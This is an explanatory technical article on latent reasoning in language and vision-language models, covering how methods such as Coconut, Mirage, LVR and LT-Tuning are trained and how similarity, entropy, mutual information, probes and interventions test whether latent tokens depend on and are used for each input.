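# Similarity and entropy as tests of whether latent reasoning depends on the input

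## Reasoning in hidden states instead of words

In latent reasoning, a language model carries out some or all of the steps between question and answer in vectors instead of words. This saves time, since a few vectors can replace a long written explanation, but it also makes the steps unreadable. Researchers therefore have to test indirectly whether the vectors hold any reasoning about the question, and they commonly use two kinds of statistics. Measures of similarity compare the vectors a model produces for different questions, or at different steps of the same question. Measures of entropy describe how spread out the vectors are, or the words the model would have produced from them.

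### The loop

An ordinary language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It stores a vector for each token in its vocabulary, the token's embedding, and it begins by replacing the tokens of the text with their embeddings. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. In each layer the vector at a given position takes in information from earlier positions (the mechanism for this is attention). The vector that leaves the last layer at a position is the hidden state for that position. To get from a hidden state h to a word, the model multiplies h by the matrix W of its output layer, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities:

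p(next token) = softmax(W h)

The softmax function makes the scores positive and scales them so that they sum to one. The model picks a token from this distribution, adds the token's embedding to the end of the sequence, and repeats the process. A model that first writes out its reasoning, as a chain of thought, may repeat the process dozens of times before it reaches the answer.

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, proposed a method called Coconut (for "chain of continuous thought"). The model uses its last hidden state directly as the input vector at the next position instead of producing a word, skipping the output layer and the embedding table. A hidden state fed back in this way is a latent token, and the sequence of latent tokens for one input is a latent trajectory. An instance is one input, meaning a question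 together with its image if there is one.

A school arithmetic problem illustrates the loop. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 such problems. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives this example: Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, so how many does she sell altogether? The written solution has two steps, 48 / 2 = 24 and 48 + 24 = 72. Coconut uses six latent tokens on GSM8K, and one pass goes as follows.

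1. The model receives the question, and the program that runs it puts a start marker after the last word.
2. The layers compute a hidden state at the start marker. Normally the output layer would turn it into a word. Here it becomes the first latent token and goes in as the input at the next position.
3. The layers process that position, with the question and the marker in view, and the hidden state that results is the second latent token. This repeats until there are six.
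4. The program inserts an end marker, and from here on the inputs are embeddings of ordinary tokens again.
5. The model produces the answer, 72, word by word. It can attend to everything before it, including the question, the markers and the latent tokens.

Written as a formula, with H for the hidden state at the last position of a sequence, the k-th latent token is

zₖ = H(question, start marker, z₁, …, zₖ₋₁)

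This formula is deterministic, so if the latent tokens come straight after the question, they can differ between two instances only because the instances differ. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) states that, in models with images, a latent token can depend on the image, the question and earlier latent tokens, but not on the answer tokens, which are generated later. Information from the question can reach the answer through the latent tokens or directly, since the model can still attend to the question's words when it answers.

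Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, use the same loop. An image encoder turns patches of the image into vectors, which enter the sequence alongside the embeddings of the question. Most of these models generate the start marker themselves to switch to latent tokens, then return to text after a fixed number of latent tokens. Some do this several times in one response.

### Two ways of training the loop

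A model must be trained to make good use of its own hidden states as inputs. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the correct output. The training data contains the correct output for each written step, but there is nothing to compare a latent token with, because nobody knows what the right vector would be.

Coconut avoids this problem by replacing written steps with latent tokens in stages. The model first trains on complete written solutions. In the first stage after that, two latent tokens replace the first written step, so in Natalia's problem the model sees the question and two latent tokens and has to produce "48 + 24 = 72" and the answer. In the second stage, four latent tokens replace two steps, and the third stage uses six. A final stage removes any written steps left in longer problems. The loss covers only the remaining text. Hao and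 colleagues stress that this objective rewards latent tokens for helping to predict the text that follows, not for compressing the steps they replaced.

The stages matter a great deal. Using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, Hao and colleagues measured 34.1% accuracy on GSM8K for Coconut, compared with 16.5% for a model that answers at once and 42.9% for one that writes out its steps. When they skipped the stages and trained with all six latent tokens from the start, accuracy was 14.4%, no better than answering at once.

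Two later methods give the latent tokens more guidance from written solutions. *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to solve each problem both with written steps and with six latent tokens. An extra loss pulls the hidden state just before the latent version's answer towards its counterpart in the written version. Without this loss, CODI's accuracy on GSM8K with GPT-2 falls from 43.7% to 24.5%. *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a second decoder, used only during training, that has to write out the k-th step of the solution from the k-th latent token alone.

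The usual recipe for images is to supply a target vector after all. Mirage, which Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Machine Mental Imagery*, is a clear case. For each training problem the developers prepare a helper image that shows something useful for the solution. In a navigation task it is the map with the correct path drawn in red arrows. The model's own encoder turns the helper image into patch features, and averaging over groups of patches reduces these to a few vectors. These vectors are the reference latents, the targets that the latent tokens have to match. Training then minimises

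total loss = text loss + γ × average distance between zₖ and rₖ

where rₖ is the k-th reference latent and γ sets how much the matching counts. During this phase the model usually receives the reference latents as its inputs at the latent positions, and not the latent tokens it would have produced itself. In use there is no helper image, and the model has to carry on from its own latent tokens.

In the next phase, the developers drop the matching term and its targets. They train the model either on text alone or with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several responses to a question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Yang and colleagues explain that strict matching can divert the model's capacity from getting the answer right.

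Four other models follow this recipe with different targets:

- LVR, by Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Visual Reasoning*, has no separate helper image. Its targets are the features of the part of the input image that matters for the question.
- LanteRn, by Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *LanteRn*, alternates text with latent tokens whose targets are averaged features of such a region.
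- ILVR, by Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Interleaved Latent Visual Reasoning with Selective Perceptual Modeling*, also alternates the two, and uses a slowly updated copy of the model to select the most relevant features of a new helper image at each step.
- Monet, by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, takes its targets from the latent tokens of a version of the model that can see the helper images.

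LVR, LanteRn and Monet all draw most of their training data from VisCoT, a dataset that Shao, Zong and colleagues introduced in *Visual CoT* (2024). It has 438,000 question-answer pairs, each with a box around the image region needed to answer the question. Researchers also test these models on two visual perception benchmarks. V\*Bench, from *V\** (2023), has questions about the attributes and relative positions of objects in 191 crowded, high-resolution images. BLINK, from *BLINK* by Fu, Hu and colleagues, recasts 14 classic computer vision tasks, such as judging relative depth, as 3,807 multiple-choice questions.

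### Why the latent tokens might ignore the question

If a model wrote "the train leaves at noon" as a step in Natalia's problem, any reader would notice that it was irrelevant. An irrelevant latent token would look like any other list of numbers. The model does not put latent tokens through its output layer, but researchers can. When Hao and colleagues did this for a word problem, they found intermediate values of the calculation among the most likely words. However, Coconut's training does not require latent tokens to correspond to words, so an unintelligible result would not show that a token is empty.

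Training does not guarantee that latent tokens carry information either. Once the matching term is removed, a latent token affects the loss only through its effect on later text. If the model can get the answer directly from the question and the image, that effect may be close to zero, and training then does little to make the latent token carry information. Wang and colleagues make a related criticism of earlier methods, that a model can memorise the text following the latent tokens instead of learning useful ones. Reinforcement learning does not necessarily help. In LVR, the reward has one part for a correct answer and one for the format, and the format part checks only that the start and end markers are present, not what is between them.

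In the matching phase, the latent tokens do have targets. A good match would make them vary with the image, but nothing would require the model to use them. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, point out that in most of the training data the reference latents encode a region of the input image, which the model already receives. They use the term latent bypass for the resulting failure, in which the model's answer does not depend on what its latent tokens contain.

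There is a hint of the same thing in the original Coconut experiments. Hao and colleagues trained a variant with the same stages but replaced each latent token with a fixed "pause" token. The input at those positions was then identical for every question, although the layers could still attend to the question and do computation about it there. On ProntoQA and ProsQA, two sets of logic puzzles, this variant scored 100.0% and 96.6%, and Coconut scored 99.8% and 97.0%, so feeding back a hidden state that varies with the question made no real difference. It did make a difference on GSM8K, where the pause variant scored 24.1% and Coconut 34.1%. The suspicion is therefore reasonable, but it has to be tested for each model and task.

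### Cosine similarity, entropy, probes and interventions

When Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* that latent tokens look much alike across inputs, "alike" means that their cosine similarity is high. The cosine similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the dot product, the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries. The denominator is the product of their lengths. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors' lengths do not affect the similarity, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) have similarity 1 although the second is ten times as long. Mirage,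 ILVR and Monet also use cosine similarity in training, to measure how well a latent token matches its target.

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution spreads over its outcomes. For probabilities p₁, …, pₙ it is

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

in units of bits. Suppose a model gives four possible next words the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75 bits. It would be 2 bits if all four were equally likely, and 0 if the model were certain of one. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and every value is smaller by a factor of about 0.69.) A latent token is a vector and has no entropy of its own. One first has to derive a distribution from it, or from a whole set of latent tokens, and there is more than one way to do that.

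Researchers use probes and interventions to study what a latent token means and what the model does with it, which neither statistic measures. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a hidden state, such as whether a request is harmful. In an intervention, researchers replace a latent token with something else, such as zeros, random noise or a latent token from another question, and check whether the answer changes. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped latent tokens between multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark in Coconut-style models. With LLaMA 3 8B as the base model, the swap barely changed accuracy, which went from 60.9% to 61.0%. Swapping written reasoning steps in the same way lowered accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%.

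## What it means for a hidden state to be specific to an instance

Researchers call latent tokens "collapsed" when they hardly differ from one question to the next, when they carry no information about the question, or when they have no effect on the answer. These are different findings, and each needs its own test:

- Variation: do the latent tokens differ between instances?
- Information: do the differences reveal anything about the instance or its answer?
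- Use: does the model's answer depend on them?

In *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting*, Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues (2026) ask the same three questions about vectors that represent graphs. If latent tokens were identical for every instance, they would carry no information about any particular instance for the model to use. In practice they are only nearly identical, so they may still carry such information, and the model may still use it.

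### Splitting the variation

Latent tokens can vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the instance. The second one may differ from the first in the same way for every question, simply because it comes second. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, separate these sources of variation for the hidden states of ordinary text, and the same arithmetic works for latent tokens. Write z(i,k) for the k-th latent token of instance i. Then

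z(i,k) = m + p(k) + a(i) + r(i,k)

- m is the overall mean, the average of all the latent tokens in the set.
- p(k) is the position effect: the average over instances at step k, minus m.
- a(i) is the instance effect: the average over steps for instance i, minus m.
- r(i,k) is the remainder. It holds the differences between instances that change from step to step.

Statisticians know this as a two-way analysis of variance. If every instance has the same number of steps, the products between different parts cancel out and the squared lengths add up:

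average ‖z(i,k) − m‖² = average ‖p(k)‖² + average ‖a(i)‖² + average ‖r(i,k)‖²

The left side is the total variance. Dividing each term on the right by this total gives that part's share. The overall mean adds nothing to the variance, regardless of its length as a vector, because it is the same for every latent token.

Here is a toy set of two instances and two steps, with vectors of two entries:

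| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instance A | (13, 7) | (7, 5) |
| Instance B | (13, 3) | (7, 5) |

The overall mean is (10, 5). The average at step 1 is (13, 5), so the position effects are (3, 0) for step 1 and (−3, 0) for step 2. The average for instance A is (10, 6), so the instance effects are (0, 1) for A and (0, −1) for B. The remainder in each cell is (0, 1) or (0, −1). The total variance is 11, of which position accounts for 9 (82%), the instance effect for 1 (9%) and the remainder for 1 (9%).

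The instance effect alone understates how much depends on the instance, because it measures only what stays constant across steps. A and B differ at step 1 and coincide at step 2, and the decomposition splits that difference equally between the instance effect and the remainder. If A and B differed by opposite amounts at the two steps, the instance effect would be zero even though the instances differed at both. The share that varies with the instance is the sum of the instance effect and the remainder, which is 18% here.

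The proportions vary widely across real models. Song and Zhong compared the size of the position effects with the size of all deviations from the mean, measuring each along the direction in which it is largest (so the ratio is not quite a variance share). The ratio, averaged over layers on web text, was 0.84 for GPT-2 and 0.14 for Llama 2. They also found that the structure can break down in the last few layers. Latent tokens come from the last layer, so these ratios can't be used to estimate the shares for latent tokens.

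The instance share of the variance does not show which properties of the input the hidden states vary with. Song and Zhong found that in ordinary text the instance effects cluster by document. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between these effects was 0.44 within a cluster and 0.10 between clusters. Latent tokens could have just as large an instance share even if they varied only with the length of the question.

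### Small differences can hold all the information

Mutual information measures how much one learns about one variable by seeing another. With X for the instance and Z for its latent token,

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z)

H(X) is the entropy of the choice of instance, and H(X|Z) is the average entropy that remains after seeing the latent token. With four equally likely questions, H(X) is 2 bits. If each question has its own latent token, the token identifies the question, and I(X;Z) is 2 bits. If the questions share latent tokens in pairs, I(X;Z) is 1 bit, and if all four share the same token, it is 0.

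This formula does not depend on the distance between latent tokens, so tokens with low variance can carry as much information about the question as tokens with high variance. For example, if latent tokens were single numbers, four of them at 0, 100, 200 and 300 would carry 2 bits about the question. Four at 5.000, 5.001, 5.002 and 5.003 would also carry 2 bits, although their variance is ten billion times smaller.

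*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains how much information a hidden state Z carries about the input X in a deterministic network. If the layers use functions such as tanh, which never give two inputs the same output, and there are finitely many possible inputs, then the mutual information I(X;Z) equals the input's entropy H(X) for almost any weights. With continuous inputs it is infinite. The network can encode its input in arbitrarily fine variations of Z without losing any information. Researchers who report lower values have usually sorted the vectors into bins first, and the result depends on the size of the bins. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) therefore treats such estimates as describing the vectors' geometry.

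Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that, with probability one, different prompts give a language model different hidden states at the last position. The distance between two prompts' hidden states is a very smooth (analytic) function of the model's parameters, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameter values that has probability zero. A single parameter setting that gives the two prompts different states rules out the first case, and the proof then shows that gradient descent does not move a randomly initialised model into the probability-zero set. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts that shared a state.

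The first latent token is a hidden state of this kind, so in a text model that meets the theorem's conditions, it identifies the question exactly, however similar it is to the latent tokens of other questions. This is also true in an untrained model with random weights, so mutual information between the latent token and the question is not evidence of reasoning.

### Information that a reader can extract

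Real models round the numbers they calculate with. Many use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant decimal digits. Between 4 and 8, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.03 apart, so 5.000, 5.001, 5.002 and 5.003 would all round to 5, losing the 2 bits. The numbers 0, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 would stay distinct, because bfloat16 numbers are closer together near zero. A large overall mean can therefore remove some of the information that latent tokens carry about the instance, though a real latent token has hundreds or thousands of entries, and some may keep information that others lose.

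Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) demonstrated a loss of this kind in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*. They took pairs of sequences that differ only in one extra repetition of the last token, and proved that the final hidden states get arbitrarily close as the sequences grow if positional information fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, the difference was near the limit of machine precision at around 50 repeated digits. Once the difference falls below that limit, the model cannot respond differently to the two sequences, even though their states would differ in exact arithmetic. Inserting a comma after every third digit kept the states apart.

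Computation sets another limit. As *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out, hidden states may pin down the input and still leave the difficulty of recovering it efficiently. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build this into the definition of information. Their example is an encrypted message, which contains everything that the plain text does but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. Let V be the set of predictors available to the reader, and Y the property that the reader wants to know. The usable information in Z is

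I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z)

H_V(Y|Z) is the lowest average surprise (negative log probability of the true value) that any predictor in V achieves with access to Z, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without Z. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z) is mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, the difference is the amount of variance in Y that a linear regression on Z explains.

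A probe estimates how much information a model of its kind can extract from a hidden state. Researchers disagree somewhat about how powerful the probe should be. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue for the most accurate one available, because every probe gives a lower bound on mutual information and a better probe gives a tighter bound. For example, if a yes-or-no property has an entropy of 1 bit and the probe's average surprise is 0.3 bits, the hidden state carries at least 0.7 bits about it. But they also show that hidden states hold exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself, and conclude that the field needs a definition of how easy the information is to extract. Ease of extraction is surely the more useful measure for latent tokens, because the layers that process them are also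 limited in what they can extract.

Usable information also makes progress on a problem measurable. Natalia's question already determines the answer, 72, so later computation cannot add to the mutual information with the answer, but it can add usable information. Across many such problems, a linear probe would predict the answer poorly from the embeddings of the question's words. If it can predict the answer or an intermediate value from the latent tokens, the model has done part of the work by then, though the probe's success does not show that the model later uses that work.

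### Why use takes an intervention

Two hypothetical models answer yes-or-no questions. Both work out the correct answer and store it in a latent token, as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The "reading" model then copies its response from the latent token. The "bypassing" model works out its response again from the question, and the latent token has no effect on that response.

| Correct answer | Latent token | Reading model | Bypassing model |
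|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1 (its own) | yes | yes |
| no | 0 (its own) | no | no |
| yes | 0 (swapped in) | no | yes |
| no | 1 (swapped in) | yes | no |

An observer who doesn't intervene sees only the top two rows, where the models are identical, so any statistic computed from questions, latent tokens and answers has the same value for both.

Conditional mutual information may look like a way out, since it measures what the latent token Z reveals about the model's answer Y beyond what the input X already reveals:

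I(Y;Z|X) = H(Z|X) − H(Z|X,Y)

But the latent token Z is a deterministic function of the input X (including any text the model wrote before the token), so both terms are zero. I(Y;Z|X) is therefore zero for both the reading model and the bypassing model, and cannot distinguish them. Luo, Dugad and colleagues (2026) nevertheless define collapse in *Mental Imagery That Matters* as this quantity being close to zero. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) make the general point in *Quantifying causal influences* that if one variable is a copy of another, the conditional information is zero even when the copy strongly influences the outcome. Removing the conditioning on X does not help. If yes and no are equally likely, I(Y;Z) is 1 bit for both models, because the question determines both the latent token and the answer.

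Use of a latent token therefore has to be defined by what happens when someone changes it. In causal notation, P(y | do(z = z′), x) is the probability that the model answers y to input x after an experimenter sets the latent token to z′, regardless of what the model would have produced. The model uses its latent token on input x if this probability changes with z′. Viveiros and colleagues derive a simple test from this definition. If a model still gives the correct answer after someone replaces its latent token with one that contains no information about that answer, the model did not need the original token.

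The replacement has to be something that the input would not have produced. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) gives the formula for "information flow", Ay and Polani's measure of mutual information under interventions that fix the background variables and randomise the variable of interest. If one fixes the question and draws latent tokens from the distribution it produces, there is only one latent token to draw, so the information flow is again zero. Janzing and colleagues instead measure how far the distribution moves when an intervention corrupts a causal link. Swapping in latent tokens from other questions is such an intervention, and it produces the bottom two rows of the table.

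*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) describes replacing latent tokens with their mean. If the mean is taken separately at each step, this keeps m + p(k) and removes a(i) + r(i,k), the part that varies with the instance. A swap replaces that part with another instance's, so the answer may move towards the other question's answer. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports such a shift after whole latent trajectories were transplanted. This shift is better evidence that the model uses its latent states than a wrong answer, which could occur because the replacement disrupted the model.

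*CALR* (2026) classes deleting latent tokens, or replacing them with random vectors of the same length, as interventions on the "interface", and swaps and constant replacements as interventions on content. In its experiments with continuous latent tokens, answers depended on the interface but were insensitive to content specific to the problem. A model can evidently need suitable vectors at the latent positions without using anything in them that is specific to the instance.

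### Posterior collapse

Researchers met a similar problem years earlier in variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE has an encoder, which turns an input x, such as a sentence, into a probability distribution q(z|x) over codes, and a decoder, which reconstructs the input from a code sampled from that distribution. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the distance between q(z|x) and a fixed distribution p(z), the prior. In posterior collapse, q(z|x) equals p(z) for every input. The code is then independent of the input, so I(X;Z) is zero, as *λ-VAE* (2026) notes.

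He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, distinguish two parts of this failure: "inference collapse", in which the encoder produces the same distribution for every input, and "model collapse", in which the decoder's output does not depend on the code. When they trained a small VAE on synthetic sequences, the decoder began to depend on the code while the encoder was still producing much the same codes for every input, and then the decoder lost that dependence. Updating the encoder more often early in training prevented this loss.

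Latent tokens can also fail in two separate ways, by lacking information or by going unused. One cause of posterior collapse applies to them too. *Forget-me-not! Contrastive Critics for Mitigating Posterior Collapse* (2022) explains that a decoder flexible enough to model the data on its own does not need the code. He et al. note that collapse is more common with strong decoders that predict each word from the words before it. A language model is such a decoder, and it can also attend to the question.

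The penalty in a VAE's loss is the sum of I(X;Z), the mutual information between the input and its code, and a second term for the overall distribution of the codes. Training therefore discourages the codes from carrying information about the input. Coconut's loss and the matching recipe for images have no such penalty. Their latent tokens can still end up without information about the input, but the loss does not directly reward this.

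VAE codes are also noisy, which restores the link between variance and information. If a code consists of a Gaussian signal plus independent Gaussian noise, it carries

½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance)

bits about the signal. That is half a bit when the variances are equal, and less than 0.01 bits when the signal's variance is a hundredth of the noise's. Noise even makes use observable without an intervention, because the same input gets a different code on each draw and one can check whether the output changes with it. Latent tokens computed by a deterministic loop have no such noise.

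## Similarity across different inputs

To find out whether latent tokens vary between instances, researchers usually run a model on many questions, take the latent token at one position from each run, and compare these tokens in pairs. The average of the comparisons is the cross-sample similarity. For N instances, its value at position k is

S(k) = average of cos(z(i,k), z(j,k)) over all pairs of different instances i and j

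In the notation of the previous section, all latent tokens at position k share m + p(k), which raises S(k). They differ only in a(i) + r(i,k), which varies with the instance.

### Computing it from the mean

A hundred instances form 4,950 pairs and ten thousand form almost 50 million, but there is a shortcut. Scale each latent token at position k to length 1 and call the results u₁, …, u_N. The cosine similarity of two latent tokens is then the dot product of their unit vectors. Let μ be the mean of the unit vectors, so that their sum is Nμ. The squared length of this sum consists of N² dot products. N of them multiply a vector by itself and equal 1. The other N(N − 1) involve two different instances, and their average is S(k). Therefore

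N²‖μ‖² = N + N(N − 1) S(k)

and so

S(k) = (N‖μ‖² − 1) / (N − 1)

For example, the latent tokens (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) already have length 1. Their mean is (0.8, 0.467), with a squared length of 0.858, so the formula gives (3 × 0.858 − 1) / 2 = 0.787. Averaging the similarities of the three pairs (0.8, 0.6 and 0.96) also gives 0.787.

With many instances, S(k) is approximately the squared length of μ. If all the latent tokens point the same way, μ has length 1 and S(k) is 1. If they cancel out, μ is zero and S(k) takes its lowest possible value, −1/(N − 1). The difference 1 − S(k) is exactly the sample variance of the unit vectors around their mean (dividing by N − 1). A similarity of 0.98 therefore means that differences between instances account for 2% of the vectors' squared length.

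The instance share of the variance leaves out the overall mean, so it is not the same as that 2%. In the previous section's toy set, the two instances have a similarity of 0.96 at step 1 and 1 at step 2, yet 18% of the variance depends on the instance.

Very different patterns can also produce the same average. If 90 of 100 latent tokens are identical and the other 10 are at right angles to every other token, S(k) is 0.81. It is also 0.81 if every pair has a similarity of 0.81, so that all the instances differ moderately and none stands out. A heat map with one row and one column per instance shows the difference, because the colour of each cell gives the similarity of that pair.

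### Monet, LVR and Mirage

Li and colleagues drew such heat maps for three vision-language models. For Monet and LVR, which handle general questions, they sampled 100 instances evenly from five benchmarks: V\*Bench, MME (general perception and reasoning), MME-RealWorld-Lite (complex real-world scenes), OCRBench v2 (text in images) and TableVQA (tables). Mirage was tuned for particular tasks, so they tested it on problems from its own spatial-planning dataset, in which the model has to find a route past obstacles. They prompted all three models to reason in latent tokens and kept only the instances in which the models did so. For comparison, they also examined text tokens, image tokens and the model's internal state after it had read the input.

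At any position, latent tokens from different instances were very similar, even when the instances came from different benchmarks. This similarity rose along the latent trajectory. Text tokens, image tokens and the state after the input all had low similarity across instances.

The state after the input is the most informative comparison. The model computes it from the whole question and image, as it does a latent token. Its low similarity across instances therefore indicates that the models already represented the instances differently when latent reasoning began. Text tokens are a weaker comparison because two responses usually have different words at the same position, while the latent tokens all follow the same start marker. Li and colleagues also tested CapImagine, a model they trained to describe in words what a helper image would show. Its hidden states during these descriptions had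 low similarity across instances, but this comparison is weaker for the same reason.

They also compared the latent tokens within each instance and averaged the resulting grids over instances. As the steps went on, the layers changed the latent token less and less, and the tokens converged. The hidden states of the first 16 tokens of a written response were far less similar to each other. The models differed in how quickly they converged, and Li and colleagues give further detail, position by position, alongside their published code:

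| Model | Latent tokens per trajectory | Across instances | Between steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | 10 | distinct at first, then nearly uniform | distinct at first, alike by the fifth step |
| LVR | 8 | mostly alike, but a few inputs stay distinct to the last step | alike from about the second step |
| Mirage | 4 | nearly uniform at every position | nearly uniform throughout |

LVR shows why collapse across steps should be distinguished from collapse across instances. It collapses fastest across steps, but by the end it has collapsed less across instances than Monet. An LVR trajectory can evidently settle almost immediately and still end up in a different place for some inputs.

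Li and colleagues attribute Mirage's uniformity to its heavily compressed training targets. They may be right, but Mirage was also tested on the least varied inputs. These were all planning puzzles, so its latent tokens had fewer differences to reflect than they would with a mixture of street scenes, tables and scanned text. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

Li and colleagues conclude from the heat maps that latent tokens encode little about the image or the question and miss even coarse differences between tasks. The conclusion about tasks is too strong, at least for LVR. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* reports a similar measurement on 697 questions from BLINK, averaging each instance's latent tokens before comparing instances. Mean similarity was 0.996 between instances of the same task and 0.991 between instances of different tasks. That difference is too small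 to see in a heat map, but a linear probe could identify the task from the averaged latent tokens with 99.9% accuracy. Li and colleagues limit their claim to current models and do not reject latent reasoning in general. They also base their argument on interventions, which usually made little difference to accuracy.

The numerical tables in their appendix cover those interventions and other accuracy results, while the similarities appear only as colours. Viveiros and colleagues supply averages for a comparable measurement. They ran four models on 300 held-out instances from VisCoT and calculated the mean similarity between latent tokens from different instances:

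| Model | Mean similarity across instances |
|---|---|
| ILVR | 0.82 |
| LVR | 0.85 |
| Monet | 0.91 |
| LanteRn | 0.98 |

The figures for Monet and LanteRn are from before reinforcement learning. Afterwards they were 0.91 and 0.97, so training on answer quality did almost nothing to spread out the latent tokens. All four values are high, but by the identity above, the variance between instances is 18% of the squared length for ILVR and 2% for LanteRn.

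### Coconut and LT-Tuning

Evidence from a text-only model comes from Liu, Min and Cheng (2026), in *Latent Thoughts Tuning*. They argue that Coconut runs into trouble because a hidden state is not the kind of vector that the first layer learned to take as input. The mismatch should be worse in larger models such as Llama 3.1 8B, which use separate tables for input embeddings and for the output layer. Their method, LT-Tuning, therefore feeds back a mixture:

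z = α h + (1 − α) e

Here h is the hidden state, and e is the average of the word embeddings, weighted by the probability the model gives each word of coming next (leaving out unlikely words). The value of α is 0.6.

To look for collapse, the LT-Tuning paper gave twenty test questions six latent tokens each and recorded the vectors that entered the model at those positions. It then reduced the vectors to three dimensions and plotted steps 1, 3, 4 and 6. Coconut's latent tokens for different questions converged to almost the same point after two steps. A version of LT-Tuning that fed back raw hidden states, without mixing, began with some spread and gradually lost it. With mixing, the latent tokens for the twenty questions were still spread out at step 6. The model's training data had at most four latent tokens in a row, so the plot is partly a test of how the methods perform beyond normal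 use.

Accuracy followed the same order. Averaged over four sets of arithmetic problems, it was 41.5% for Coconut, 45.3% for the version without mixing and 68.8% for full LT-Tuning. Liu and colleagues also trained a version with pause tokens in place of latent tokens, which reached 61.6%. A pause token is the same vector for every question, so its cross-sample similarity is 1 by construction. This version's accuracy suggests that uniform inputs alone do not explain Coconut's low score. The mismatch between hidden states and normal inputs is a more likely cause, and it may produce both the collapse and the errors.

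Because of the mixture, e also differs between any two questions that lead the model to expect different next words, whether or not the model has worked anything out.

Liu and colleagues made the plots with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. A three-dimensional plot keeps only the top three directions. Dropping the others cannot increase the distance between two points, so points that are far apart in the plot are also far apart in the full space, and the spread of LT-Tuning's latent tokens at step 6 is real. However, points that coincide in the plot may still differ in the omitted directions. Twenty vectors can vary in as many as 19 directions, of which the plot omits 16. This omission is especially serious if the axes were computed from several methods pooled together, because they would mostly reflect the method with the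 most scattered vectors, and Coconut's smaller differences could lie almost entirely in the omitted directions.

A PCA plot does not show cosine similarity either, because PCA first subtracts the mean. For example, the vectors (100, 10) and (100, −10) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but a PCA plot of the two would place them at opposite ends of an axis, 20 units apart. LT-Tuning's latent tokens could therefore be well spread in the plot and still have a cross-sample similarity as high as LanteRn's. Comparing them with the vision-language models would require calculating S(k) from the full vectors.

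### Choices that change the result

LVR now has two published similarity figures, 0.85 on VisCoT and about 0.99 on BLINK. The variance corresponding to the first is more than ten times that of the second. The measurements used different questions, combined the positions differently and may have used different trained versions of the model. Several such choices can change the figure substantially even if the model reasons in the same way.

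**Position.** Monet's latent tokens are distinct at the start and nearly uniform at the end, so similarity would be much higher at the last position than at the first. Averaging over positions hides this difference, and the result also depends on whether the tokens are compared before or after averaging. Suppose two instances have the same latent token repeated at seven of eight positions, and their tokens at the remaining position are orthogonal to each other and to the repeated token. The average of the eight similarities is 0.875, but averaging each instance's tokens first and then comparing the two averages gives 0.98.

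*Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* averaged latent tokens for its BLINK figures and warns that averaging can hide changes in a few positions. It also introduces the ReaLVR model, whose training pulls latent tokens towards the relevant part of the image and away from parts of other images. On a measure of how strongly variation concentrates at particular positions, ReaLVR scored 0.07, Monet 0.02 and the versions of LVR 0.01. Averaging therefore probably loses the most detail for ReaLVR.

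Models that alternate text and latent tokens add a further complication. The third latent token may follow a short sentence in one response and a long paragraph in another. Some of the difference between the two tokens then comes from the text the model has already written.

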